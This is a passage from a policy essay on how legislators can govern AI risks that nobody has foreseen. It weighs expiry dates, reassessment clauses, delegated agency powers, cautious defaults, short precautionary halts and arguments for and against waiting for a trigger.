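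But a reassessment takes time, and the old rule stays in force meanwhile. Reassessment also gives people who never liked the rule a chance to weaken it. A clause that set a deadline and a temporary safeguard would be stronger, but its drafters would have to choose the safeguard without knowing the danger.

An expiry date makes policymakers review a decision even if no one has noticed a problem. Drafters who expect unpleasant surprises should put the date on the permission to use a powerful model, so that the developer must make a fresh case for it. If a safety requirement expires instead, the public loses protection unless legislators act. Even with the date on the permission, renewal can become routine, as it did with Translarna. Much can also change before the date, since a capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two.

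Legislators can also let an agency update the rule, as the EU has let the Commission do with its computation threshold. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) warns that creating an agency is hard to reverse, because it gives particular people powers that could take a political battle to remove. Karnofsky suggests starting with institutes that can publish advice but not enforce it, then giving them more or less power depending on how credible they prove. Reuel and Undheim add that an agency may come to depend on the companies it regulates, because they have most of the expertise.

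The remaining precaution is to treat a model as dangerous by default when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It works well for a listed danger with a known safeguard. For unlisted dangers, the default needs a limit, because no developer can prove that its model is safe against hazards nobody has imagined. If the heated town demanded such proof, it would never pump. The default also becomes more burdensome as tests get worse. With an estimate as uncertain as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, a cautious official would have to assume the 270 hours.

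### How much discretion comes back?

All of these precautions leave some of the decision for later, which is what the authors of a contingent rule were trying to avoid.

| Provision | What drafters can settle now | What someone must judge later |
|---|---|---|
| Several signposts | What to monitor, and how many signs must agree | Whether the signs still have anything to do with the danger |
| Harm or near misses | The size of loss that counts, and the deadline for reports | Whether AI caused the event, and how close it came to disaster |
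| Reassessment clause | The assumptions, and the deadline for a new plan | Whether an assumption has failed, and what should replace the plan |
| Expiry date | The date, and what lapses | Whether to renew |
| Delegated power | Who may change the rule, and within what limits | Every change |
| Cautious default | Who has to prove what | Whether the evidence is clear enough |

This discretion is most dangerous when the person using it gains by carrying on. If the general clause let the heating company decide what looked wrong, the company would rarely find anything, because the residents bear the damage. An engineer who works for the county doesn't have that incentive, though she may be too cautious if people blame her for disasters but not for cold houses.

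Drafters can also make it easier to stop than to restart. The engineer might be allowed to halt the pumps for two weeks for any reason she is willing to publish, but need the council's agreement for a longer halt. In a 13-week winter, a needless two-week halt would cost about £1.5 million, which is small compared with £60 million. If two weeks is long enough to find out what is wrong, she should stop the pumps on a suspicion well short of proof. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is similar, except that OpenAI's own staff decide whether the alert is false.

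An AI developer would find a two-week halt harder to accept if its rivals could continue, and the halt wouldn't help if investigators needed a year. But it would let officials act on an unlisted danger before legislators have agreed on a response.

### The case against waiting for a trigger

Karnofsky describes people who would restrict AI now, delaying development until risk management is mature enough to give high assurance of safety. Lead times partly support their view. If a safeguard takes three years to prepare and capability doubles every four months, the trigger for starting work has to be set at about 0.2% of the dangerous level. Models may have passed that point already, or they may be so far from dangerous that nobody could recognise it. Either way, the developer should start work on the safeguard immediately.

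That is a reason to prepare now, and a reason to stop development only if the safeguard can't be ready in time. People who would stop anyway can point to the arsenic. If unlisted dangers are likely enough or bad enough, never pumping is the best policy, whatever triggers are listed. But Karnofsky thinks mature risk management could take decades, so waiting for it might mean losing very large benefits. A general halt would also need a rule for ending it and a way to hold governments and companies to it once they saw what they were giving up.

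Others would delay regulation until there is better evidence of harm. Rules based on immature ideas can obstruct useful work without preventing harm, and Anthropic's threshold for autonomous replication turned out not to mark the danger the company had expected. Naam's data suggest that alarming forecasts may greatly overstate what models can do at work. Waiting seems reasonable for harms that start small and can be put right, such as most fraud.

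It is a poor policy for harms that may be very large the first time they occur. If a response takes 12 months and the capability doubles every four months, models will be eight times as capable by the time the response takes effect. Likewise, the arsenic would already be in the water. Karnofsky prefers to publish rough rules early and revise them often, as software companies do with their products. He would judge a company partly by how often it improves its rules. Frequent revision is a good way to learn, but a rule that changes every few months does little to restrain the company that writes it.

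A different group would spend less effort on lists and more on permanent institutions with skilled staff. Reuel and Undheim recommend something close to this under the name adaptive governance, in which regulators, companies and researchers keep revising the rules as the technology changes. The strongest argument for such institutions is that people can notice things no one told them to look for, as AISI's testers did. Kydland and Prescott's objection to discretion is also weaker for a danger nobody has foreseen, because companies can't plan around a response to something they haven't imagined, though they can still plan around an institution that usually gives way.

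An institution also needs information and power. AISI can test models before their release, but it acknowledged in a November letter that outsiders often cannot check whether developers follow their own safety requirements. It planned to follow the letter with draft voluntary standards. If its testers found a danger that no existing law covered, they could tell the prime minister within a day, but a new law might take as long as the AI Act did.
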